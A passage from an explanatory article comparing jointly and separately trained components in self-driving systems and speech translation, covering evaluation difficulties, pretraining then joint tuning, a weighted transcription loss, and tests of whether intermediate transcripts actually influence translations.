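Developers of self-driving cars also disagree about joint training. Mobileye develops its components separately, while Waymo trains its components together but keeps their results readable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote two of the papers in favour of intermediate answers, both work at Mobileye, so the theory is not entirely separate from this commercial dispute.

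Fleet crash rates cannot show whether joint training makes a driving system more reliable, because they also depend on each company's sensors, maps, routes and speeds, the weather where it operates, and how quickly it moves into harder areas. A controlled comparison would keep the car, the training recordings and the test routes the same, and change only whether planning errors are used to train the perception models. It would have to be very large, because serious failures are rare.

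A simulator makes comparing a jointly trained system with a chain much cheaper, but it can favour one of them. For instance, if the simulator gives the planner a perfect list of objects, the comparison leaves out the perception errors that joint training is supposed to help with.

### Training the parts apart and then together

Developers can also train the parts separately and then tune them together. Separate training uses the plentiful data for single steps and makes the final answer a much more informative signal during the later tuning. In the example with the sloping lines, suppose separate training raises the accuracy on each slope from 55% to 95%. With three images, the final answer and the guesses about two of them then give the right slope for the third 90.5% of the time, up from 50.5%. Glasmachers's experiment with the well-tuned digit reader suggests that developers should prepare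 all the parts this way, not only the first.

Many SpeechLLMs already follow part of this plan, since their speech encoders often come from models that other developers trained for recognition or translation. The Kurdish researchers did something similar on a small scale, training the speech encoder of one direct model on English recognition first because they had so little translated speech that the model risked overfitting. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues entered a chain in the 2026 competition, partly because chains had done best the year before. They suggest that developers may also learn from a strong chain which speech and text models to combine in a later SpeechLLM.

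Joint tuning can make the intermediate output unreadable, because nothing in the final error requires the recogniser to keep producing proper English. To prevent this, developers can keep both errors in the training:

total error = translation error + λ × transcription error

The number λ sets how much the transcript counts. If λ is zero, the first part can come to output any code that helps the second. If λ is very large, the first part learns almost as it would alone, because the translation error hardly affects it. Developers can choose a value in between by tuning the system with several values and comparing the translations and transcripts on recordings held back from training.

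The method still requires access to both models' parameters and some recordings paired with translations. It also loses some of a chain's convenience, because earlier tests of each model no longer apply once the models have adapted to each other.

A readable transcript is also less useful if the translation does not depend on it. Gradients cannot pass through plain words, so a jointly tuned recogniser may send the translator its internal numbers and print the transcript only for people to read. The word "weather" might then be correct in the transcript while the German translation is about ether. Correcting a faulty transcript by hand would not change the translation, so Ng's method of tracing failures would no longer work.

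Developers can test for this by changing a word in the transcript and checking whether the translation changes. If it does not, the transcript is not affecting the translation. If the translation follows every change, even when the recording clearly contains a different word, the translator is not using the recording. Romero-Díaz and colleagues found the second problem in a model that received both the recording and the transcript, and largely fixed it by corrupting some transcripts during training.
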